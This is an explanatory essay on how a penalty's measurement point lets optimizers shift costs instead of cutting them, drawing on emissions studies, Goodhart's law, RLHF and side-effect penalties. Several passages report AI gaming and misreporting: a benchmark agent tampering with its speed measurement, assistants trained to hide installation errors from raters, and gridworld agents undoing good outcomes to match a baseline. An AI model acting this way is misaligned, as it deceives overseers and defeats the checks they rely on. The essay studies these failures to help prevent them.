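# How the place where a cost is measured decides what an optimizer can hide

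## What does it mean to hide a cost from a penalty?

A penalty on a cost is based on a recorded number, and someone decides where and when to record the cost and against whom. Whoever faces the penalty can lower that number by reducing the cost or by moving it to where nobody records it. Moving it is called cost shifting, and it happens in pollution control, in company accounts and in the training and testing of AI systems.

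Suppose a factory pays a tax on the smoke from its own chimney, and most of that smoke comes from smelting. The owner could fit a filter, or stop smelting and buy the metal for a little more from a supplier across the river. Either option reduces the smoke measured at the chimney and lowers the tax bill, but only the filter makes the air cleaner.

Something close to this seems to have happened in Britain. Since 2013, listed UK companies have had to publish the greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but not their suppliers' emissions. The rule doesn't tax emissions, so the pressure comes from investors and the public. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (Deng, Hung and Wang, 2024) compared 321 of these companies with 522 European ones between 2008 and 2018. Relative to the comparison group, the UK companies' own emissions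 fell, their suppliers' estimated emissions rose by 4.3 percent, and the total hardly changed.

The supplier figure is the less reliable one, because few companies publish it and a data vendor estimates the rest. So Deng and colleagues also looked at what listed suppliers emitted directly. Emissions rose among the UK companies' foreign suppliers and fell among their British ones, which had to report under the same rule. One would expect this if emissions were moving to wherever nobody had to report them. But the same paper cites an earlier study of the UK rule that found no change in supplier emissions, and another that found little sign of companies moving emissions to foreign suppliers. Steimer, in *ESG Investing's Blind Spot*, summarises a 2026 study by Yan, Zhang and Li on companies under pressure from environmentally minded investors. That study also found lower direct emissions, some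 shifting to suppliers and no fall in the combined figure, but it used the same vendor's data, so its support is only partly independent.

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and repairs software by calling a language model many times, using tools such as a file reader or a test runner between calls. Suppose its developer wants to lower the cost of running it, and penalizes it for the length of its final answer in tokens, the units of text (often parts of words) a language model reads and writes. The agent can cut its closing message from a page to a line and still read files, reason and retry exactly as before.

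Shortening the final answers would barely lower the bill. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 real coding sessions from 43 developers and priced them at the providers' published rates. Everything the models wrote, including their reasoning, made up 11.2 percent of the cost, and the final answers are only part of that. Re-reading the context that piles up over a session made up 59.5 percent. Commercial products already treat answer length and reasoning separately. OpenAI gives developers one setting for how detailed the answer should be and another for how many reasoning tokens the model generates first, so asking for a shorter answer need not reduce the reasoning.

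### The terms

An optimizer is anything that searches for the option with the best score, such as a training process, an AI agent working on a task, or a company subject to a rule. The true cost is everything the penalty's designer wants to keep low, wherever and whenever it arises. The measured cost is the part of the true cost that counts toward the penalty, limit or score. The measurement point is where and when someone records the cost, and against which party. Cost shifting means lowering the measured cost by moving cost away from the measurement point instead of eliminating it.

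For the factory, the true cost is all the smoke from making its product, and the measured cost is the smoke from one chimney. The measurement point is that chimney, in this tax year, under this owner's name. For the coding agent, the true cost is all the computing the task uses, and the measured cost is the tokens in the last message.

Many of the AI cases come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical score, called the reward, as it can. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. A designer who wants to keep some cost low can multiply it by a penalty weight, which sets how much reward each unit of cost takes away, and subtract the result from the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the weight is 0.1 per thousand tokens, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens nets 0.7 points.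 Such penalties are common. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of ways to shorten the reasoning of language models, describes a length penalty as a primary strategy.

The weight sets the strength of the penalty but doesn't change which tokens the counter counts. If the counter skips some tokens, a larger weight increases the incentive both to use fewer tokens and to put them where the counter skips them.

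### Four ways to lower the number without a saving

The factory can serve for all of them.

- The cost moves to another place: the owner sends the fumes out through a roof vent that has no meter.
- The cost moves to another time: the furnace runs at night, and the inspector reads the meter by day.
- The cost moves to another party's account: the owner sells the furnace to a neighbour and buys back what it makes.
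- Someone alters the measuring device: the meter now reads half of what passes through it.

In the first three categories, the meter accurately measures whatever passes it but misses the rest, while in the fourth the reading itself is false. The categories overlap in practice. For example, sending the smelting across the river moves its cost to both a different place and a different account.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible. Such a robot could push things into the wrong cabinets and under tables. That would change only where the clutter is, not who owns it or when it exists.

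The best evidence on timing comes from air pollution. Some American monitoring stations run only one day in three, six or twelve, on a schedule that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published on its website. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study the one-day-in-six schedule and found significantly worse air on the days between readings. Zou attributes the difference to short-term suppression of pollution on monitored days. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found fine-particle pollution about 9 percent higher when one-day-in-three stations were offline, and about 4 percent higher when daily stations were offline. These modest gaps can matter because the federal standard is a threshold. Among the stations with worse air on their offline days, 18 percent would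 switch from indicating that their area meets the standard to indicating that it fails.

A cost can move from one account to another without anything physical changing. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied companies that sold polluting plants when they came under environmental pressure. Pollution did not decline after the sales, but the sellers got better environmental ratings and lower compliance costs. The buyers were companies under weaker pressure that had supply-chain ties or joint ventures with the sellers.

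An optimizer can also hide a cost by interfering with the measuring device. *InferenceBench* (2026) asks AI agents to speed up the software that runs a language model. One agent's submission reported 118 million tokens per second, with 6.4 nanoseconds per token. The model was no faster and, judging by the run's records, the agent's code had interfered with the measurement. The submission also passed the benchmark's separate check on answer quality, with 122 correct answers against a threshold of 121.6. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term reward tampering for the general danger that an agent acting in the real world may be able to reach its reward function, which has to exist somewhere physical, on a computer or in a person's head.

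Hiding a cost and actually saving it both lower the measured cost. To tell them apart, one has to add up the cost across places, periods and parties, before and after, and see whether the total fell. In the pollution studies, this took a second source of data, from satellites or from the suppliers' own emissions. Many cases are partly a saving and partly a shift. If a filter keeps 10 tonnes of soot out of the air, but making and running it puts 3 tonnes into the air somewhere else, the saving is 7 tonnes. This is why a formal model of cost shifting uses a ratio instead of a yes or no.

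A penalty can also produce a real saving that the designer doesn't want. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes how this happens in language models. When the length penalty is too heavy, the reward for a long correct answer sinks toward zero, training pushes answers below the length the model needs, and accuracy collapses. The model really does use fewer tokens. The designer's mistake was setting the penalty too high rather than counting tokens in the wrong place, so a better way of counting them would not fix it.

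### Hiding needs no intent

A policy can hide a cost without planning to, because selection for a high score is enough. With the same weight of 0.1 per thousand tokens, training might try two policies. One finds a shorter route to its answers, using 1,000 tokens and getting nine in ten right, for an average score of 0.8. The other does the full 3,000 tokens of work but passes 2,000 of them to a helper model whose tokens aren't counted. It is always right and averages 0.9, so training keeps it. Nothing in this process represents the idea of concealment; the second policy scores higher because it can do more work without a larger penalty.

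The clearest examples come from evolved programs, which no one would suspect of having a motive. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects dozens of them. One involves GenProg, which repairs faulty software by producing many variants and breeding from those that pass the most tests. In one project, the experimenters limited how much processor time a variant could use, to avoid runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Sleeping does not count as processor use, so these programs stayed within the limit but never returned a result.

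Another case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* comes from Ofria, who was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs, without any awareness of the test, had evolved to stop copying whenever those inputs appeared. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. The programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed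 along each line of descent, in real time, in the normal environment.

Dharna and colleagues make the same point about agents that played the dungeon game NetHack for score. Many stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of descending. They were maximising the feedback they got and "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

Companies and governments may hide costs intentionally, but intent is hard to establish. The EPA Office of Inspector General states that its figures do not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site. UCLA Anderson Review reports on a working paper covering more than 13,000 companies, in which those that disclosed emissions had lower direct emissions than the others but higher total emissions when their suppliers' share was included. The researchers suggest that the disclosing companies had moved emissions to suppliers "intentionally or not". Companies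 that choose to disclose may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that any emissions moved. Zou's evidence points more toward intent, since cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. For the person setting the penalty, motive affects whom to blame and perhaps how fast the next gap will open, but it does not change the total cost.

### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

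Cost shifting belongs to a larger family of problems described by Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that he was responding to monetary measures that broke down once central banks adopted them as targets. Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

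*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional kind, the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so the option with the best score tends to be a little worse than its score suggests. In the extremal kind, strong optimization leads to unusual situations where the old correlation no longer holds. In the causal kind, someone changes the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. In the adversarial kind, someone else exploits the measure for their own ends. Cost shifting looks most like the causal kind, and also like the adversarial kind when a company does it knowingly.

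Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that the degree of damage depends on how the discrepancy between goal and measure is distributed. They construct a case of harmful over-optimization in which very large discrepancies are not especially rare.

Specification gaming is the version of the problem that AI researchers discuss most. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their example, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead.

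The height reading in the stacking example was correct and complete, but height was a poor description of stacking. When a cost is hidden, the designer may have described the goal well, and may even be measuring the right kind of thing, such as smoke or tokens, but only some of it. The harm can also differ. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), following a definition by Skalse and others, reserves "reward hacking" for cases where optimizing the stand-in makes the true objective worse. Pure cost shifting can leave the true cost unchanged, as with the UK companies' total emissions, and such a case falls outside that definition even though the penalty has achieved nothing.

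The question here, which part of the cost goes unmeasured, is narrower than Goodhart's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples that show the difference. In the first, a language model learns to write long explanations because the model that scores it associates length with quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, but the extra length is visible and easy to count. In the second, a drone earns reward for giving network coverage to people on the ground, and it hovers close to them while its battery runs dangerously low. The reward measures the coverage correctly but leaves out the cost of draining the battery.

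## When does a penalty reduce a cost, and when does it only move it?

Whether a penalty reduces a cost or only moves it depends largely on which is easier for the optimizer, and a short formula makes this precise.

Let t stand for a whole course of action, meaning everything the optimizer does from start to finish, including whatever it gets others to do. R(t) is the reward the course earns, M(t) is its measured cost, and w is the penalty weight. The optimizer picks the t with the highest value of

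R(t) − w·M(t).

The true cost enters this expression only through M. Suppose two courses of action have the same reward and the same measured cost, but one uses twice as much electricity at a site without a meter. They get the same score whether w is 1 or 1,000, so the penalty does not steer the optimizer away from the extra electricity use.

A reward that ignores a cost doesn't by itself push the cost in any direction. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), which is about AI systems that promise to follow instructions on how to work and then don't, gives a theorem for cases where the reward depends only on what a model writes and the user's benefit depends only on what the model does. The same text can accompany different behaviour, and the reward is the same either way. To conclude that models will on average promise more than they do, the theorem must also assume that training favours text that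 sounds helpful.

Under a cost penalty with weight w, an alternative that lowers the measured cost by ΔM and gives up ΔR of reward scores higher whenever w·ΔM is larger than ΔR. The factory's filter and its unmetered roof vent both have to meet this condition, and the vent usually meets it more easily. Cost shifting therefore requires an unmeasured route that gives up little reward compared with the penalty it avoids, and a search that finds it.

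An optimizer sometimes fails to find a way around a penalty. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient, the usual method for training language models by reinforcement. It moves probability toward outputs that score above the current average, and the push on each output is proportional to how often the model already produces it. They proved that if the reward is wrong only for outputs the starting model hardly ever produces, training ends up almost where it would have with a correct reward. A trick for dodging a token counter may therefore never spread if the model produces it only once in a billion attempts. But the proof covers a much simplified policy with a single input, and it requires these outputs to be exponentially rarer the longer training runs.

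### A worked example with two routes

A company has 100 units of work to do. It does m of them at a site with a meter and u at a site without one. Each measured unit costs it w in penalties. Using the other site is a nuisance that grows with use, and the company values that nuisance at 0.01·u². So it minimises

w·m + 0.01·u², with m + u = 100.

Moving one more unit saves the company w and adds about 0.02·u of nuisance, so the company stops at u = 50·w, or at u = 100 if that is smaller. For the designer of the penalty, the true cost is 1 per measured unit and 1.5 per unmeasured unit, perhaps because the second site has older machinery.

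Without a penalty, all the work stays at the metered site and the true cost is 100. At w = 1, the company moves 50 units. The measured cost falls from 100 to 50, but the true cost rises to 50 + 75 = 125. At w = 2, the company moves everything, so the measured cost falls to zero while the true cost rises to 150.

The leakage rate is the rise in unmeasured true cost divided by the fall in measured cost, here 75/50, or 150 percent. A penalty lowers the total cost if the rate is below 100 percent and raises it if the rate is above that. The soot filter removed 10 tonnes and added 3 elsewhere, so its leakage rate was 30 percent. The rate was close to 100 percent for the UK companies whose total emissions hardly changed.

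Suppose instead that the second site is the newer one, and the true cost of an unmeasured unit is only 0.6. The company behaves as it did before, because it never included the true cost in its calculation. The leakage rate is now 60 percent, so the shift reduces the total true cost, and a designer would be wrong to block it.

| Penalty weight | Measured cost | True cost, if an unmeasured unit costs 1.5 | True cost, if it costs 0.6 |
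|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 125 | 80 |
| 2 | 0 | 150 | 60 |

The meter gives the same readings in both worlds, so nobody can tell from the meter which world they are in.

Most optimizers can also eliminate work as well as move it. Suppose the company is using the older site again, at 1.5 per unit, and can eliminate s units of work at a nuisance of 0.02·s². At w = 1 it moves 50 units, eliminates 25 and leaves 25 on the meter. The measured cost has dropped by three quarters, but the true cost is 25 + 75 = 100, the same as before. A larger w increases both responses in the same two-to-one proportion, until no measured work remains.

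Making the detour harder does change the proportion. If the nuisance of moving work rises to 0.04·u², the company moves only 12.5 units at w = 1 and still eliminates 25. The true cost falls to about 81, but the meter reading rises from 25 to 62.5, so anyone who judges the policy by the meter will think it has got worse.

### Paying for one task among several

Economists encountered this problem in employment contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that an AI designer is in much the same position as someone drafting a contract, since both have to translate what they want into terms that work in practice. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and teachers have limited attention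 to divide among them.

In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks at some personal burden, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to a noisy measurement. Suppose the employer can measure only basic skills. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is

B₁ − B₂·(C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort the teacher withdraws from thinking skills for each extra unit put into basic skills. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and the teacher withdraws half a unit, the best bonus rate is 0.5. If thinking skills are worth 3, the formula gives −0.5. A negative rate would pay teachers for lower scores, which they could easily arrange, so the sensible bonus is then zero. Risk-averse teachers and noisy tests shrink the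 rate further.

By the same reasoning, if the designer also counts the two-site company's nuisance as a real loss, the best penalty weight is 1 minus the leakage rate. At 60 percent leakage, the best weight is 0.4. At 100 percent or more it is zero, so the designer should drop the penalty or change the measurement.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and without these the job is worth nothing. The best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor is risk-neutral. The contractor is happy to put in some hours anyway and, without a bonus, doesn't care how they are divided, so the owner can ask for the division they want. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead the contractor to spend all of those hours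 on finishing on time. The owner gets a decent job because the contractor is indifferent about how to divide the hours, whereas in the formula above indifference let the cost escape.

This depends on strong assumptions: the two kinds of effort draw on the same hours, the unmeasured part is essential, and the worker does some good work unprompted. Where the employer can't rely on these, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest other methods. The employer can restrict the competing activity instead of rewarding the desired one, which is like raising the nuisance of the unmetered site. It can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Or it can let the worker own the machine, so that the worker pays for wear and tear, which nobody can measure well. In the formula, ownership puts the missing cost inside R(t).

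How much of this applies to AI depends on what does the optimizing. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave language models tasks from experiments on human effort and found that promising them money, which in a prompt is only text, had no detectable effect on their performance. Rewards in training do change behaviour, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to that case. Its agent divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. The agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the designer's real goals, which it has absorbed to some degree. If the evaluation influences the agent at all, the agent puts too little effort into the aspects the evaluation doesn't cover.

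Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs a separate check. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 things to evaluate and 20 tools give 210. Evaluation budgets rarely grow that fast, so the share that gets evaluated tends toward zero. But this count doesn't reflect how much is at stake in each one. The argument is also weaker for costs than for quality. Wang and Huang reject a single overall score because it gives only one dimension of feedback, but a single total can still include every part of a cost, as the electricity bill for a whole building includes the power used at every socket.

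Few experiments have directly tested the multitask prediction on language models, and one related experiment had mixed results. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to produce diagrams of business processes and varied the weight that the reward gave to each kind of quality. Extra weight on semantic quality, roughly how faithfully the diagram captures the process, lowered syntactic quality by 0.128 points, a trade-off like the one the theory predicts. But semantic quality itself also fell by 0.027, which the theory doesn't predict. The reward included all these qualities, so the experiment shows what happens when a quality gets relatively little weight, not what happens when it is left out.

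### Which kinds of effort can a score bring about?

The designer of a penalty may have several readings and can choose how to combine them. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when some combination will get an agent to do what the designer wants.

In their example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score, and a student can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Dishonesty then raises either score alone faster than studying does. But matching one hour of studying on both scores would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all, so studying is the fastest way to raise the two together. If scores rise in proportion to effort,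 studying is the best choice under any grade that puts between a third and two thirds of its weight on the test.

If an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each score, the student can gain the same points in 40 minutes, with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying. No grading rule that rewards higher scores will then get the student to study at all. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a rule can induce the desired effort only if the agent can't replace that effort with a smaller amount of something else without lowering any score. When this condition holds, a weighted sum of the scores is enough.

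Penalizing several measures of cost can help, because a real saving often lowers several of them, while a trick may lower only one. Suppose a developer penalizes a coding agent for both tokens and running time. Passing work to a helper model whose tokens nobody counts still takes time. Trying several solutions at once saves time but uses more tokens. A shorter solution lowers both measures, so it can have the lowest total penalty even if each trick lowers one of them further. But running several uncounted helpers at once also lowers both, and if that is easier than finding a shorter solution, no choice of weights will fix the problem.

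The result assumes that the designer knows how each kind of effort affects each reading, and that the agent optimizes perfectly. The first assumption limits the theorem's usefulness, because a designer who already knew every trick would need it less. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes some of the result's assumptions by covering pass/fail tests, more general costs of effort, and agents who are unsure of the rule.

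Repeated testing can also help, because a trick usually has to be performed again for every test, while a real improvement lasts. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) finds that, for an agent facing a series of tests, a unit of improvement that costs c has an effective cost of (1 − βγ)·c, where β and γ are fractions that reflect how much the agent cares about the future and how much of the improvement persists. If improving costs 3 and gaming costs 2, an agent facing a single test does better by gaming it. If βγ is 0.5, the effective cost of improving falls to 1.5, and a well-designed series of tests can make improving worthwhile. An agent trained one episode at a time, with nothing carried over, still faces the full cost.

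*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to several copies of one AI model, each with its own reward. Combining the copies' outputs can produce a result that no single reward would get from one copy, because it is hard to induce a mix of many activities with one score. Combining outputs doesn't always help, and the paper characterises which ways of combining them can.

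### When the meter is a person

Much AI training relies on human judgement instead of a meter. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's attempts, and training rewards the model for the kind of attempt they prefer. The measurement point is then whatever the rater sees. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed RLHF when the rater sees only part of what happened.

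Their main example is an assistant that installs software. After setting up a graphics driver, it has to install CUDA, a package for running computations on Nvidia chips, and the installation may fail. The assistant can skip it, attempt it normally, or attempt it while discarding any error messages. The rater reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater must guess whether the assistant never tried or tried, failed and hid the error. When the rater thinks the second explanation unlikely enough, they prefer a log that doesn't mention CUDA to one that shows an error, and RLHF trains the assistant to discard the errors. The installation still fails just as often. In a small simulation, the assistant's behaviour switched at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

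Lang and colleagues define two failures, both relative to the policy that is truly best.

- Deceptive inflation: the policy makes raters overestimate its results by more, on average, and looks better to them as a result.
- Overjustification: the policy makes raters underestimate its results by less, but its true results are worse.

Overjustification, the less familiar problem, occurs when an optimizer adds a real cost to make its work visible, rather than hiding one. In a second example, a successful installation normally prints nothing, and a suspicious rater takes the lack of output to mean that the assistant skipped the job. So the assistant learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. A designer who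 tightens a measurement should expect some overjustification as well.

Lang and colleagues' theorem covers cases where the truly best policy differs from the one that looks best to raters. If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, the policy that looks best must show at least one of the two failures. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the logic as a sum: a policy that is truly 3 points worse than the best one can be rated higher only if raters' errors raise its score by at least 3 points more than they raise the best policy's. The theorem doesn't predict the size of the loss. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who choose in a consistent, if noisy, way. Lang and colleagues regard these assumptions as optimistic and expect real raters to do no better.

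One remedy is to build the rater's beliefs into the training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases where standard RLHF had missed the best policy. It succeeded in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, where a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the rater would mind errors being discarded. The method also requires knowing what raters believe about the things they can't see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that the method's guarantee no longer holds when the assumed model of those beliefs doesn't cover the true one.

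Li and colleagues instead add a second AI system, a monitor that reads the full record of what the agent did and reports any deception. A verifier checks each report, and a confirmed report reduces the agent's reward. They prove that honesty is the agent's best policy if the expected penalty exceeds what the agent would gain from deception the evaluator can't see, provided the verifier's errors stay small. In a role-playing task with small language models, this reduced deception by 26 percent more than the strongest alternative. A larger penalty weight helps here because the penalty falls on the hiding itself, which requires measuring the whole record rather than only the final answer.

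Even a complete record of an interaction doesn't cover what happens to the user afterwards, and *RLHS* (2025) points out that Lang and colleagues leave this out. Someone may read every word of an assistant's advice, rate it highly and regret following it a month later. *RLHS* proposes simulating the consequences first, then collecting the rating with hindsight.

### How bad can it get?

In the two-site example, the damage stopped at 150 because there were only 100 units of work to move. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an optimizer that keeps pushing on an incomplete objective. A person values several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the objective includes only some of them. If the optimizer settles, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimizer could reduce one of them further and use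 the freed resources to improve an attribute in the objective.

In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can't add up to more than 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 on each of those two and zero on the others, for a total of about 14.

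That loss is limited because the attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any level if two conditions hold: going far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. Many hidden costs do not meet the second condition. For example, a language model can hide only as many tokens as it uses. Pollution or damage to other people's property can grow much larger before reaching a limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi define a strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum, and a case in which the measure stays informative however hard it is optimized.

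Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under their conditions, almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. Their theorem is about extreme outcomes, but its reasoning fits the requirement that an optimizer's search must find an unmeasured route before it can move a cost there. A penalty can work for years and then fail when a better optimizer arrives, even if the penalty hasn't changed.

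In one of the two solutions Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, a person regularly revises the objective so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement only if the optimizer changes the world slowly between revisions and wastes nothing. An optimizer that can destroy a great deal for a tiny gain can do unlimited harm before the first revision, so the safest choice is to switch it off at once.

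The other approach is to require the optimizer to leave every unmentioned attribute as it was. Any gain on the objective is then a real gain, because the optimizer can't get it by making those attributes worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this is hard to arrange, since the unmentioned attributes are presumably numerous and nobody has a list of them. Researchers have instead tried to penalize changes to the world in general.

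## Can an agent satisfy a side-effect penalty and still cause the side effects?

An impact measure is a penalty meant to keep an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. Suppose a robot has to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The penalty should make the robot go around the vase even if the designer never thought of vases. Agents have found ways to break the vase while keeping the penalty low, and the available ways depend on how the designer defines a change.

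A flat ban on irreversible changes would be too strict, because nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

reward − w·d(s; s′)

Here s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d measures how far s is from s′, and w is the penalty weight. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the second or two the robot saves by walking through the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

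On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna explained the larger hope behind side-effect penalties. Many imagined AI catastrophes are side effects, such as when a system told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into them. A general rule against large impacts might prevent these even if the designer fails to describe exactly what people want.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It works well if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, laid out as a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. But an eaten dish is a departure from the starting state, and under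 two of the three deviation measures they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt, which they call interference.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. This baseline fails in another gridworld, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so keeping it intact counts as a change. Suppose the penalty for this is 1 point per step. An agent that rescues the vase on step 2 of a 20-step episode and leaves it off the belt finishes with 32 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt instead, it keeps nearly all 50 points, because the vase soon breaks and the world matches the baseline again. Under most versions of the penalty, the trained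 agents put the vase back.

In this behaviour, known as offsetting, the agent undoes the good effect of its task to return to the baseline. A factory robot with the same incentive might build a car, collect its reward and then take the car apart.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. At each step, the penalty compares the actual world with one in which the agent skipped only its latest action. The agent is therefore penalized once, when it takes the vase off the belt. On the next step the safe vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

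However, this shorter comparison misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt, where it will break five steps later. Right after the action, the vase is intact in both worlds. By the time it breaks, the agent's latest action is a different one, and the vase would have broken with or without that action, so the penalty never counts the broken vase.

### Inaction rollouts

The usual fix is an inaction rollout. After each action, a model of the world predicts what would happen if the agent now did nothing for a while, and what would happen if it had skipped the action and then done nothing. If the agent has just put a vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first prediction but survives in the second, so the agent incurs the penalty before the vase breaks.

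Rollouts can miss late effects or give them little weight. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later step, so they miss any effect that comes after it. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences at all later steps, but with weights that shrink over time. If each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, lasting damage that begins after 500 steps counts for less than 1 percent of the same damage beginning immediately. Rollouts also require a model that predicts the damage, and both groups gave their agents a perfect one.

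Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. The predicted outcome is a wreck whether or not the agent has just spilled coffee on the seats, so the penalty for the spill disappears.

Krakovna has since moved away from the stepwise baseline for a different reason, which she explained on AXRP. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go out and buy food. The baseline now includes the open door and whatever the wind or a burglar does next. Closing the door would change that outcome, so it incurs a penalty. People would want the agent to undo this effect of its own preparations, but the stepwise baseline discourages it from doing so.

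She now prefers something closer to inaction from the start, and would prevent bad offsetting through the task reward. A designer who pays for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of paying once for the rescue, gives the agent a reason to keep it intact. (The single payment had caused trouble before. In her first version of the vase gridworld, the agent kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off again to collect the reward each time.)

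Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, doubted that this would work for more ambitious tasks. If an AI system discovers a cure for cancer, people live longer and do many things they would not have done in the inaction world. The reward would have to cover all of those good consequences, or the agent would have a reason to cancel them. Krakovna said she had no good answer. Her later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), proves that in worlds without chance events, its method gives the agent no incentive to interfere. The proof assumes a policy that represents what happens by default, and the paper leaves choosing that policy to future work.

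### Measuring the distance from the baseline

One obvious deviation measure is how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline. This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as return becomes impossible, so the agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. In another of the gridworlds, a box blocks the way to the goal. Every push makes the exact starting arrangement unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Pushing the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, therefore incurs no larger penalty than pushing it to a place from which the agent can still move it. The agent took the shorter path and pushed the box into the corner.

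Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead:

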